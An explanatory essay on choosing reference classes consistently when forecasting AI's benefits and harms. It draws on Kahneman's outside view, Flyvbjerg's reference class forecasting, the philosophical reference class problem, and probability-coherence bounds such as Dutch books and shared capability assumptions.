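# Choosing reference classes consistently when forecasting AI's benefits and harms

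## What a reference class is and why benefits and harms may get different ones

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to a future event. The base rate is the share of those cases in which a given outcome occurred. For example, someone forecasting whether a new restaurant will last three years can check what share of earlier restaurants did. Many people forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, from the history of other inventions or upheavals. They often use one class for its benefits and another for its harms, and that choice can determine the forecast before they consider any evidence about AI itself.

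Suppose one forecaster expects AI to make people much richer because electricity did. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, she looks at past technology scares that came to nothing, such as the warnings that computers everywhere would fail at the start of the year 2000, and gives a probability close to zero. A second forecaster thinks disaster is likely because of what happened to other species as humans spread across the planet. He expects few benefits because he compares AI to overhyped inventions that disappointed.

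Each of them has made a paired forecast, meaning one forecaster's probabilities for a benefit and for a harm from the same technology. They know the same history and neither has made an arithmetic mistake, yet they reach opposite conclusions. Nearly all of the difference comes from which cases each forecaster looked at for each question.

A forecaster can sometimes use different reference classes for benefits and harms without seeming inconsistent. For example, a doctor may use other drugs for the same disease to judge whether a new drug will work, and drugs with a similar chemical structure to judge whether it will damage the liver. But if any class is acceptable for either question, a forecaster can reach whatever pair of numbers she likes.

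Published writing on AI contains milder versions of the same habit. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology when discussing risks and to the Industrial Revolution when discussing productivity and work, and calls these views complementary. The paper is more even-handed than the invented pair, since it also counts pollution and lost occupations among the results of industrialisation. It uses the comparisons mainly to recommend policies, such as containment and liability in the nuclear case and skills and infrastructure in the industrial one. Mixing precedents does little harm for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone uses them to estimate probabilities.

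Many of these arguments concern transformative AI, a term that Open Philanthropy (a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving) introduced in 2016. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition uses past transitions to specify how large the change is, but not how much of it is good.

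### Inside view, outside view

The habit of starting from similar cases owes much to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the best-known illustration is one of Kahneman's own failures. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

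Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox recalled that about 40 percent of them had never finished. The rest, as far as he could remember, had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was similar to everyone else's. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but the ministry never used it.

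The team made its first estimates from the inside view, using the details of its own case, the chapters written and the chapters left. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. Kahneman calls the close match between that record and the eight years a fluke, and claims only that a forecaster can use a well-chosen class to find roughly where the answer lies.

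Knowing more about a project can make a forecast worse, and *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why. A building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent snags, each with a 10 percent chance, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. People who think through a plan step by step rarely appreciate how high that chance is. The completion times of past buildings include the delays from such snags, whether or not anyone thought of them beforehand.

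In the textbook story, Fox's reference class showed whether such teams finish and how long they take. Nobody asked him how many of the finished textbooks any school had used, even though use in schools was the benefit the project existed to produce. This matters for paired forecasts because a reference class can contain evidence about a benefit that forecasters never ask about.

### The method in three steps

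Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which governments use. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out its three steps.

1. Choose a class of past, similar projects. It must be broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be truly comparable.
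2. Compile the outcomes of those projects into a distribution, so that the forecaster sees the whole spread as well as the average.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

For example, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compiled the cost overruns of 172 completed road projects for the UK Department for Transport. Four in five had ended no more than 32 percent over budget. A manager planning a £100 million motorway can use these overruns to set a budget without guessing what will go wrong. The budget should be £132 million if the manager accepts a 20 percent risk of overspending, or £115 million if the manager accepts a 50 percent risk.

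Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about 25 percent to allow for contingencies and optimism, for a total of roughly £320 million. Independent reviewers used a reference class of 46 comparable rail projects, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009). They estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being exceeded, and that the client would need £400 million to reduce that chance to 20 percent.

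Step 3 hides a choice. The plain version assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than its class. Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure had five steps, because it let the inside view back in, in a measured dose. The forecaster makes an intuitive guess, estimates how well such guesses usually track outcomes, and then pulls the guess toward the class average:

forecast = class average + r × (intuitive guess − class average)

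Here r is the correlation between past guesses and outcomes, which is 0 if the guesses are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose that books of some type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. The editor thinks that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that into a rough r of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast becomes 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. They acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, warn that adjusting away from the class can reintroduce the old bias, and want strong evidence before anyone does it.

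Step 1, choosing the class, is harder than it looks. In a 2003 article quoted in *The outside view*, Lovallo and Kahneman imagine a manager planning a plant that will make olefins, a family of basic chemicals, with a new processing technology. Chemical plants of any kind that used a new process may be a better class than existing olefin plants, the obvious choice, because the newness of the technology may matter more to the outcome than the product does. In a 1949 passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general problem that one event fits many classes, which yield different probabilities.

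Even so, the steps already show a mistake by both opening forecasters, who defined their classes by outcome instead of choosing a class first and then counting outcomes. "Technology scares that came to nothing" excludes every scare that proved right, so its base rate of harm is zero no matter how often such warnings come true. "Overhyped inventions" likewise excludes every invention that lived up to expectations. The first forecaster would have to count all serious warnings about new technologies, including those that came true, and the second all inventions that were expected to bring great benefits, including those that delivered them.

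Something similar can happen when people compare AI to nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that people liken AI to electricity because it is general-purpose, but prefers a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies that can cause catastrophes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews such work, finds that the case for the comparison often rests on the size of the potential harm. That may be a good reason to study how governments handled nuclear weapons, and the review finds writers using the analogy for such cautionary lessons. But it is a poor reason to treat the nuclear record as evidence of how likely or how large AI's harms will be, because nuclear weapons were put in the reference class for the size of their harm.

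### Why construction is an easy case

Flyvbjerg's projects suit the method unusually well, partly because so many of them are finished. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investments from 104 countries, including dams, roads, tunnels and power plants.

The outcomes can also be measured, using conventions that planners agreed on before anyone argued about a particular bridge. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) compares construction costs at completion with the budget at the time of the decision to build, and traffic in the first full year of operation with the forecast. These measures are narrow and leave out maintenance, for example, but two people who apply them to the same railway will get about the same figures.

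Researchers can test a reference class when they have many cases and reliable measurements. Flyvbjerg and colleagues did this with 18 road projects in Hong Kong. For each project, they built the class from the other 17 and checked whether the recommended budget would have covered the one left out. The budget meant to be enough half the time was enough for 9 of the 18 projects, and the one meant to be enough 80 percent of the time was enough for 14, or 78 percent. The class could have failed this test, but 18 is a small number of projects, and the test cannot show that roads in the next decade will behave like those in the last.

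The remaining advantage is that the records cover costs and benefits for the same projects, though fewer projects have both than this suggests. Flyvbjerg and Bester had both figures for only 327 of their 2,062 investments, and Flyvbjerg's earlier data included both for just twelve urban rail projects. Those twelve went over budget by 40.3 percent on average and drew 47.8 percent less traffic than forecast. Where both figures exist, a forecaster can check whether the projects that cost more than planned also delivered more, which two separate averages can't show. Some did, such as the Great Belt bridge in Denmark, which cost 45 percent more than its planners expected and brought 90 percent more benefit. But for 80 percent of investments, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost.

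The construction record also gives some reason to distrust paired forecasts in general. Planners did not, on average, overestimate costs or underestimate benefits for any of the eight types of investment in the 2021 data. Their errors on both made projects look better than they were. Flyvbjerg attributes this partly to honest optimism and partly to promoters who skew the numbers to win funding. The pair used by the first forecaster in the opening leans the same way. The data include no comparable group of habitual pessimists, so we can't use them to estimate how often people err as the second forecaster does.

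AI lacks most of these advantages, at least for the largest questions. We have no completed case of transformative AI. The two transitions in its definition make a reference class of two, and the nuclear comparison makes a class of one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call artificial general intelligence (systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans) unprecedented and say historical analogies for it are of limited value. They also say the field is short of resolved forecasts, which are needed to check anyone's accuracy. Forecasts of test scores or company revenue can be checked within a year or two, but a track record on those is very different from one on revolutions.

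Forecasters also lack firm measures of transformative change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what would count as change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. If two forecasters cannot agree on whether the event has happened, choosing a reference class will not settle their dispute.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than anything on record, and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky went further and called some prediction problems essentially unique, such as when a cure for leukaemia will be found. They wrote that an expert facing such a problem has only the details of the case to go on. When past cases exist but look too different to compare, they suggested forecasting a different quantity. For example, the costs of developing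 two unrelated products may be impossible to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget compare quite well.

When a forecaster has a record of a technology's benefits but not its harms, or the reverse, the gap is largely due to a lack of effort. Electricity, for example, raised output and also killed people. Historians can look up both, so a forecaster who cites electricity for AI's benefits could also cite it for AI's harms.

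### Three possible answers

A strict answer to the opening question is that a forecaster must always use the same class for benefits and harms. Anyone could check whether she followed this rule, and both invented forecasters break it. But it would also forbid the doctor from using two sets of drugs, which seems too strict.

The opposite answer is to let forecasters use whichever class they find most informative for each question, even if the classes don't match, because many classes fit and often none is plainly right. This leaves room for judgment, and a forecaster with a long record of accurate forecasts might reasonably ask for it. But both invented forecasters would satisfy this rule, and a reader would have no way to tell their forecasts from their preferences.

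A middle answer allows different classes if the forecaster gives a reason based on how each outcome comes about. In an extended version of the olefin plant example, the manager might forecast construction costs from plants with new processes, because new processes cause overruns, and forecast sales from existing olefin plants, because buyers do not care how the olefins were made. She could have given both reasons before looking up any figures. The two forecasters from the opening need reasons of the same kind. The first has to explain why warnings about AI resemble the false alarms more than the warnings that proved right, and the second has to explain why a technology able to displace humanity would disappoint its customers.

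## Why one event fits many classes

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn noticed that any person or event has an indefinite number of attributes, each of which puts it in a different class. His example was John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who may or may not benefit from a stay in Madeira. Venn supposed that the island harms nine out of ten English visitors but helps nine out of ten consumptives. Smith's chance of benefiting is therefore 10 percent if he is classed as an Englishman and 90 percent if he is classed as a consumptive.

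The two statistics are compatible. Suppose that 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have visited Madeira, that 100 visitors were both, and that the stay either helped or harmed each of them. Venn's figures hold if the stay harmed all 100 English consumptives and 800 of the other 900 English visitors, and helped all 900 of the other consumptives. They also hold if it helped all 100 English consumptives and 800 of the other 900 consumptives, and harmed all 900 of the other English visitors. So the two statistics don't show what share of people like Smith benefit, which could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

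Smith has a 0.1 probability of benefiting as an English visitor and a 0.9 probability as a consumptive. In the philosopher Alan Hájek's terms, we have a conditional probability for each class but no agreed unconditional probability. Smith would like to know the probability for English visitors who are consumptive, and no formula derives it from the other two. The problem is worst when neither class contains the other, as here.

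### Reichenbach's rule

Reichenbach proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010) quotes and largely accepts this rule in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*. For example, an insurer with good figures for fifty-year-old men should use them for a fifty-year-old man, rather than figures for all humans.

The first of Hájek's two objections is that "reliable" is vague. Franklin imagines a surveillance video on which 18 of 20 cars went through a red light, which suggests a 90 percent chance that the defendant's car did too. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for that figure (Wilson's) runs from about 70 to 97 percent. That range may be narrow enough for some purposes and far too wide for others, and Reichenbach's rule does not include a cut-off. For a class of two cases that both had the outcome, the same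 formula gives 34 to 100 percent. It also assumes that the cases were drawn at random from a larger population, which the agricultural and industrial revolutions were not.

The second objection is that we cannot rank classes by narrowness when they overlap but neither contains the other, as with English people and consumptives. There may be fewer consumptives than English people, but that doesn't determine which fact matters more to Smith's health. The class of English consumptives is narrower than both, but it is the one for which we have no statistics.

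Franklin sensibly adds that a class should be narrowed only by relevant attributes. An attribute is relevant if it correlates with the outcome in the data, or if people have good background reasons to think it does. In one American case, a court needed to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers at that airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but toll collectors would have been a poor reference class because the job had no apparent bearing on how much heroin he carried.

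Relevance rules out silly classes, but it does not help when two relevant classes conflict. Franklin uses an old example about Jones, a Texan philosopher in an imagined world where 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. He calls the problem of combining the two figures unsolved. If they were close, it would hardly matter which one we used. When they are this far apart, he thinks any combination is unreliable, and people are left to argue about whether being Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth.

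### Do other theories of probability escape?

Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in a class that have some outcome. On that view, an event without a class has no probability. Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the rival views have the same problem in other forms.

The classical view of probability divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally possible ones, which requires deciding how to divide up the possibilities. In a standard puzzle, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and the task is to find the chance that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. The answer is 1/2 if all lengths are treated as equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are, although these are three descriptions of the same cubes.

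On the logical view, probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and "Smith is English" supports a different conclusion from "Smith has consumption". On the propensity view, probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and we can describe the same event as the product of many different set-ups.

The subjectivist view matters most here, because many people who forecast AI would say that their probabilities are degrees of belief and that reference classes are only an aid. A subjectivist who wants her beliefs to match known frequencies still has to choose which frequency to match. She can avoid that choice by requiring only that her beliefs cohere with one another. But Hájek calls such permissive accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. A coherence requirement would also permit both of the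 invented forecasters from the start of the discussion.

Hájek then splits the problem in two. The metaphysical question is what the probability of X really is. He thinks we can dissolve it by accepting that probability always relates an event to a condition. P(X given A) and P(X given B) can then differ and both be correct, because there is no unconditional P(X). The epistemological question is which of these probabilities a person should use. Hájek concedes that this question remains, since Smith still needs a probability to decide whether to go to Madeira.

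### Choosing a class with data

Statisticians have had some success in choosing reference classes when they have plenty of data. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, starts with a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants a low background risk, so she proposes women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The company proposes smokers, or women who take hormones, because their background risk is higher. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her.

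Cheng's answer is that choosing a class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too broad ignores real differences, like a straight line drawn through curved data. A class that is too narrow picks up noise, like a wobbly curve that passes through every point and predicts the next one badly. Statisticians already have criteria for balancing the two errors. A common one, which Cheng uses, is the Akaike information criterion:

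AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower score is better. Suppose that 20 of 200 women in a comparable town with no spill developed cancer (these numbers are invented), and that we can divide the women in different ways.

| Division of the 200 women | Cancers | k | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 200 | 1 | 132.0 |
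| Smokers and non-smokers | 11 of 50 and 9 of 150 | 2 | 124.8 |
| Owners of blue handbags and everyone else | 11 of 100 and 9 of 100 | 2 | 133.8 |

Dividing by smoking improves the score, so the company would have a point. Dividing by handbags fits the data slightly better than no division, but not by enough to justify estimating a second rate. Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model. A court doesn't need to find it, because it only has to decide which side's class is better, but a forecaster working alone has no opponent to limit the choice to two.

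Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) ran a much larger test on company sales in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*. For each firm, they built a class of past firms that resembled it on one measure, such as profit margin, and used the distribution of those firms' later sales growth as the forecast. They then checked where the firm's actual growth fell in that distribution. If the classes are good, about a tenth of firms should fall in the bottom tenth of their distributions, about half below the median, and so on.

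The study tested reference classes on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. Grouping firms by past changes in operating margin produced the best classes, and for growth one year ahead, the best version differed from the expected percentages by only 0.17 points on average. The tests also showed that classes of firms in the same industry, which analysts commonly use, did worst at one, three and five years, though not at ten.

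In 2018, 43 analysts expected Amazon's sales to grow by between 14 and 23 percent over the next year, which put their forecasts between the 77th and 88th percentiles of its reference class. Theising and colleagues reasonably conclude that the analysts should have good reasons for such optimism. But the test of these classes checks whether the spread of outcomes is right across thousands of firms. In a stable economy, a class containing every firm could pass it too, so passing does not prove that Amazon's class was the right one for Amazon.

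In a follow-up, *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, Theising (2024) matched firms on several measures and cut the errors by 38 to 71 percent, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked. Theising also points out that a good class always depends on what is being forecast. This supports the example of the doctor with two sets of drugs, because firms with similar sales growth can go bankrupt at different rates. The doctor and the analyst both have a record that shows which similarities matter for which outcome, but the AI forecaster lacks one.

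Some disagreements between classes shrink when people make many predictions at once. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission, and both look accurate overall but often disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein published a procedure in 2023 for reconciling them:

1. Collect the patients for whom the models differ by more than some margin, and separate those for whom the first model gives the higher number from those for whom the second does.
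2. Take the larger group and look at what happened to patients in it. If one model says 30 percent on average and the other 50, and the true rate is 48, the first model is wrong about that group.
3. Correct the model that failed, which reduces its overall error, and start again.

The process has to stop because the error cannot fall below zero, and when it stops, the models agree about nearly every patient. Getting two fairly good models to agree within five percentage points on 95 percent of patients takes roughly 34,000 records, ignoring constant factors. That is a lot for one hospital ward but not for a health system. The procedure still does not determine the probability for any particular patient.

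None of this works for a one-off event. With a single case, step 2 has nothing to average. The event either happens or doesn't, and both outcomes are consistent with a forecast of 10 percent or 90 percent. Cheng's criterion needs outcomes for many people in each proposed class. The sales method needs at least 20 past firms per class, did best with 30 years of candidates, and assumes that the mechanism linking margins to growth stays the same. Transformative AI would, by definition, change how the economy works, so that last assumption is least safe in the case we want to forecast.

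Someone would have to decide what counts as a technology, a benefit or a harm before we could try to make AI less of a one-off by putting it in a big table of technologies and using the criterion to choose a class. The statistical methods are for choosing among classes inside a dataset that everyone accepts, but people arguing about AI disagree about the dataset.

### Reference class tennis

Forecasts of the same event can differ widely depending on the reference class. In an early online argument about AI, a writer called taw on the discussion forum LessWrong put the expected "singularity" (a sudden leap driven by machine intelligence) in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". By taw's count, such beliefs have come true 0 percent of the time, and on that basis the singularity almost certainly will not happen.

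The economist Robin Hanson used the history of growth instead. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two million years of world output with three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Multiplying output by a few hundred takes roughly eight doublings, or 120 years at the recent pace of about 15 years per doubling. Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode could begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

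Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to improve itself abruptly, called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) offered a third class, made up of the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to carry on much as before will look absurdly cautious. He added that, whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled whichever class had given the right forecast.

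Taw and Hanson could both be right about the past, just as Venn's two statistics could both be true. Most prophecies may have failed, and economic growth may also have sped up enormously on two occasions. The first claim is about what people believed and the second is about what economies did, so they conflict only when someone applies both to AI.

Each class also has its own flaw. Someone who predicted in 1800 that steam power would remake ordinary life was right, so taw's zero holds only if we don't count such people as believers in a new world. For the worst harms, the zero would be guaranteed anyway, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Hanson's class contains only accelerations that happened, so it gives some indication of how fast a new growth mode might be, but not of how likely AI is to start one. It also contains only two transitions, between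 three modes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggests that there may have been five eras, counting the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but warns that the earlier ones are very speculative.

Yudkowsky thought the outside view works when the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to each other, like balls drawn from the same barrel. For example, a student who planned to finish three assignments nine or ten days early, but finished each a day or two before the deadline, will probably do the same with the fourth. He thought self-improving AI had no such set of past cases and preferred to reason about causes, though he accepted that this would yield only weak and vague predictions.

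Hanson objected in the comments that he had written far more about AI than one extrapolation and had never tried to end the discussion. He also asked what track record people had when reasoning with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". His question is fair, because even if the growth record is too thin to trust, a causal story about something nobody has yet observed is not obviously better.

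Yudkowsky is right that none of these classes can settle the question, but comparing them shows what a person has to assume to reach each answer.

| Class | Answer for AI | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world (taw) | Almost certainly no transformation | People who expect one are making the same mistake as earlier prophets |
| Growth modes (Hanson) | Perhaps a far faster economy within a century | Whatever sped up growth before can do so again, and AI could be the cause |
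| Origin of life and of human design (Yudkowsky) | A break larger than farming or industry | AI that improves itself differs from other technology about as much as life differs from dead matter |

People can look for evidence about each assumption. To test the first, they could check whether those who expect transformative AI have been right about smaller steps, since few prophets could claim such a record. To test the second, they could ask whether AI can replace the human work that now limits growth. Both questions are hard, but they are about AI, and the answers could change someone's mind.

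Averaging the classes would hide the assumptions behind them. Suppose a forecaster takes taw's class to imply 0 percent and Hanson's to imply 80, and averages them to get 40. If she then splits taw's class into religious and political prophecies, at 0 percent each, her average drops to 27, although she has learned nothing. Stating the assumptions also makes her forecasts of benefits and harms easier to compare. Taw's class covers new worlds "good or evil", so if she uses it to dismiss a catastrophe, she needs a further reason not to dismiss an age of abundance as well.

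## When two classes are consistent and when they contradict each other

Probability theory restricts how the probabilities of related events combine, but not where a forecaster gets them. She can take the probability of a benefit from the history of electricity and the probability of a harm from the history of nuclear weapons, and the two may be consistent. Using two reference classes is not incoherent in itself, so anyone who thinks the paired forecast contradicts itself has to find the contradiction in the probabilities or in the assumptions behind them.

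The standard test comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one joint distribution fits all of them. De Finetti proved that this is true exactly when there is no Dutch book, which is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a profit.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the theorem to test AI forecasts of the next day's returns on pairs of stocks. When they asked about each stock separately, the answers about one could not contradict the answers about the other, so the combined set was exactly as incoherent as the worse of the two. Adding questions about both stocks at once, such as whether one would rise and the other fall, raised the guaranteed profit. Likewise, any probability for a benefit from AI is compatible with any probability for a harm until someone specifies how the two events are related.

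### What two numbers leave open

Let B be a benefit and H a harm. Adding P(B) and P(H) counts the cases where both happen twice, so

P(B or H) = P(B) + P(H) − P(B and H)

The left side cannot exceed 1, so P(B and H) must be at least P(B) + P(H) − 1. It also can't be negative, and it can't be larger than the probability of either event alone. Together these give

max(0, P(B) + P(H) − 1) ≤ P(B and H) ≤ min(P(B), P(H))

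Suppose a forecaster gives the benefit a 70 percent chance and the harm a 40 percent chance. The chance of getting both is between 10 and 40 percent. It is 28 percent if the events are independent, but the two probabilities alone don't establish that they are.

| | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and harm | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| Benefit only | 60% | 42% | 30% |
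| Harm only | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 18% | 30% |

All three columns are consistent with the same paired forecast, but the chance of getting the benefit without the harm is twice as high in the first column as in the last. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of the benefit and the probability of the harm, yet disagree on how likely the benefit is to come without the harm.

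If B and H can't both happen, their probabilities can add up to at most 100 percent, so forecasts of 70 percent for B and 40 percent for H contradict each other. A bettor could sell the forecaster one ticket for 70p that pays £1 if B happens, and another for 40p that pays £1 if H happens. The bettor would collect £1.10 and pay out at most £1.

Whether two events exclude each other often depends on when they happen. Human extinction by 2100 rules out people being ten times richer in 2100, but it doesn't rule out a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2045.

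### The capability that both outcomes need

Forecasters rarely violate these bounds. For example, the first of the two forecasters from the start expects AI to increase wealth as electricity did and dismisses catastrophe as another false alarm. If she gives the benefit a probability of 50 percent and the catastrophe 1 percent, her numbers are coherent, as is any other pair that totals less than 100 percent, whether or not the events exclude each other.

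A stronger constraint appears when both outcomes need the same thing. Let C be the event that AI reaches some level of ability by some date, and suppose that neither B nor H can happen without it. P(C) is the forecaster's capability assumption. Every case of B is then also a case of C, and likewise for H, so

P(B) = P(C) × P(B given C)

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C)

P(C) is the same in both lines because it is the probability of the same event. It also has to be at least as large as both P(B) and P(H). *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes both steps among ten checks for AI forecasters. One check is that an event can't be more probable than another event it implies. The other is that the probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

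The forecaster who gives the benefit 50 percent must therefore give the capability at least 50 percent. Dividing her 1 percent for the harm by that gives a P(H given C) of at most 2 percent. So she thinks that if AI becomes powerful enough to make people much richer, there is at least a 98 percent chance it will not cause the catastrophe. She may have good reasons to believe that, but she has to defend it as a claim about safety.

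She can't defend it by saying that machines that powerful are a fantasy. If she gives C a probability of 2 percent when the subject is catastrophe, a bettor can buy a ticket from her for 2p that pays £1 if C happens, and sell her one for 50p that pays £1 if B happens. He makes at least 48p whatever happens. If B happens, so does C, and the two payouts cancel. If C happens without B, he gains another £1.

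Dividing one line by the other also removes P(C) altogether:

P(H) ÷ P(B) = P(H given C) ÷ P(B given C)

If the conditional probabilities stay the same, raising or lowering P(C) changes both forecasts by the same proportion. Doubt about whether AI will ever reach C is therefore a reason to lower both forecasts, but it can't explain why one is fifty times the other.

### When the harm prevents the benefit

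The second forecaster expects disaster and few benefits, giving, say, 40 percent to the harm and 5 percent to the benefit. His P(C) must be at least 40 percent, so his P(B given C) is at most 12.5 percent. That low figure may be sound if the harm prevents the benefit, for example by killing the people who would have become richer. Otherwise it looks odd, because a technology able to displace humanity should also be able to do something useful.

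In that case the benefit (B) and the catastrophe (H) exclude each other and both need the capability (C), so P(C) must be at least the sum of P(B) and P(H), which is 45 percent. The chance of the benefit if the capability arrives and the catastrophe does not is the informative number, and it depends heavily on P(C).

| P(C) | Harm, given C | Benefit, given C and no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 89% | 100% |
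| 60% | 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 44% | 10% |

In the first row, the forecaster thinks powerful AI will probably kill everyone but will make them rich if it doesn't, so the risk of catastrophe explains all of his pessimism about benefits. In the last row, that risk explains much less of his pessimism, because he thinks there is a 90% chance that people won't become rich even if humanity avoids catastrophe. He needs another reason for that estimate, such as a belief that a few owners would keep the gains.

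### When the two outcomes need different things

All of this assumes that B and H need the same level of ability by the same date, but often they don't. For example, AI tutoring that helps most schoolchildren needs far less able machines than an AI takeover does. Call the lower level C₁ and the higher level C₂. Anything that reaches C₂ has also reached C₁, so P(C₂) can't be larger than P(C₁). *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ordering with elections, where a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

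A forecaster can then consistently give the tutoring a 50 percent chance and the takeover 1 percent if she thinks C₂ is very unlikely. But she has to apply that forecast of how capable AI will become to all her other forecasts about AI. If she also expects AI to cure ageing, and curing ageing needs C₂ too, her forecasts contradict each other again.

The difference can run the other way too. A criminal may need only a moderately capable system to do damage, while some cures may need a much better one. And some harms don't need the capability at all. If investors have borrowed heavily to pay for data centres, a crash is more likely when AI disappoints. The general formula covers these cases:

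P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + P(not C) × P(H given not C)

For example, suppose P(C), the probability that the capability arrives, is 60 percent, and the chance of a crash is 5 percent if it arrives and 30 percent if it doesn't. The forecast for a crash is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 percent. A forecaster with a higher P(C) should worry less about this harm, but the benefit and harm forecasts still have to use the same P(C).

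If B and H both require C, the minimum chance of getting both is also higher. P(B or H) can't exceed P(C), so the lower bound on P(B and H) rises from P(B) + P(H) − 1 to P(B) + P(H) − P(C). In the earlier example of 70 and 40 percent, a P(C) of 80 percent narrows the chance of getting both from between 10 and 40 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. Treating B and H as independent would give 28 percent, which is below that minimum.

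### How a class can smuggle in a capability assumption

Few people state P(C) when they forecast from reference classes, but the class usually implies a value for it. In an invented example, people warned about 100 technologies. Sixty never did what their inventors promised. The other 40 did, and four of those caused the harm people had feared. The base rate of harm is 4 percent across the whole class and 10 percent among the technologies that worked.

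Suppose a forecaster estimates AI's benefits from inventions that worked, such as electricity, and its harms from all 100 warnings. Her estimate of benefits then assumes that AI will work, while her estimate of harms gives it only a 40 percent chance, because most of the feared technologies failed before they could hurt anyone. If her forecast of benefits implies that AI has an 80 percent chance of working, she should multiply that by the 10 percent rate of harm among the feared technologies that worked. The probability of harm is then 0.8 × 10 = 8 percent, double the raw base rate.

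The error also occurs in reverse. Someone who estimates AI's harms from powerful technologies, and its benefits from everything that promoters have hyped, has assumed success when estimating the harms and mostly failure when estimating the benefits. In both cases the two estimates may look compatible. The contradiction shows up only when someone checks how many members of each class reached the ability in question.

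### Whether consistent forecasts are better forecasts

A coherent forecast can still be terrible. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. No bettor can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, yet the forecast is still terrible, which raises the question of whether consistency is worth the effort.

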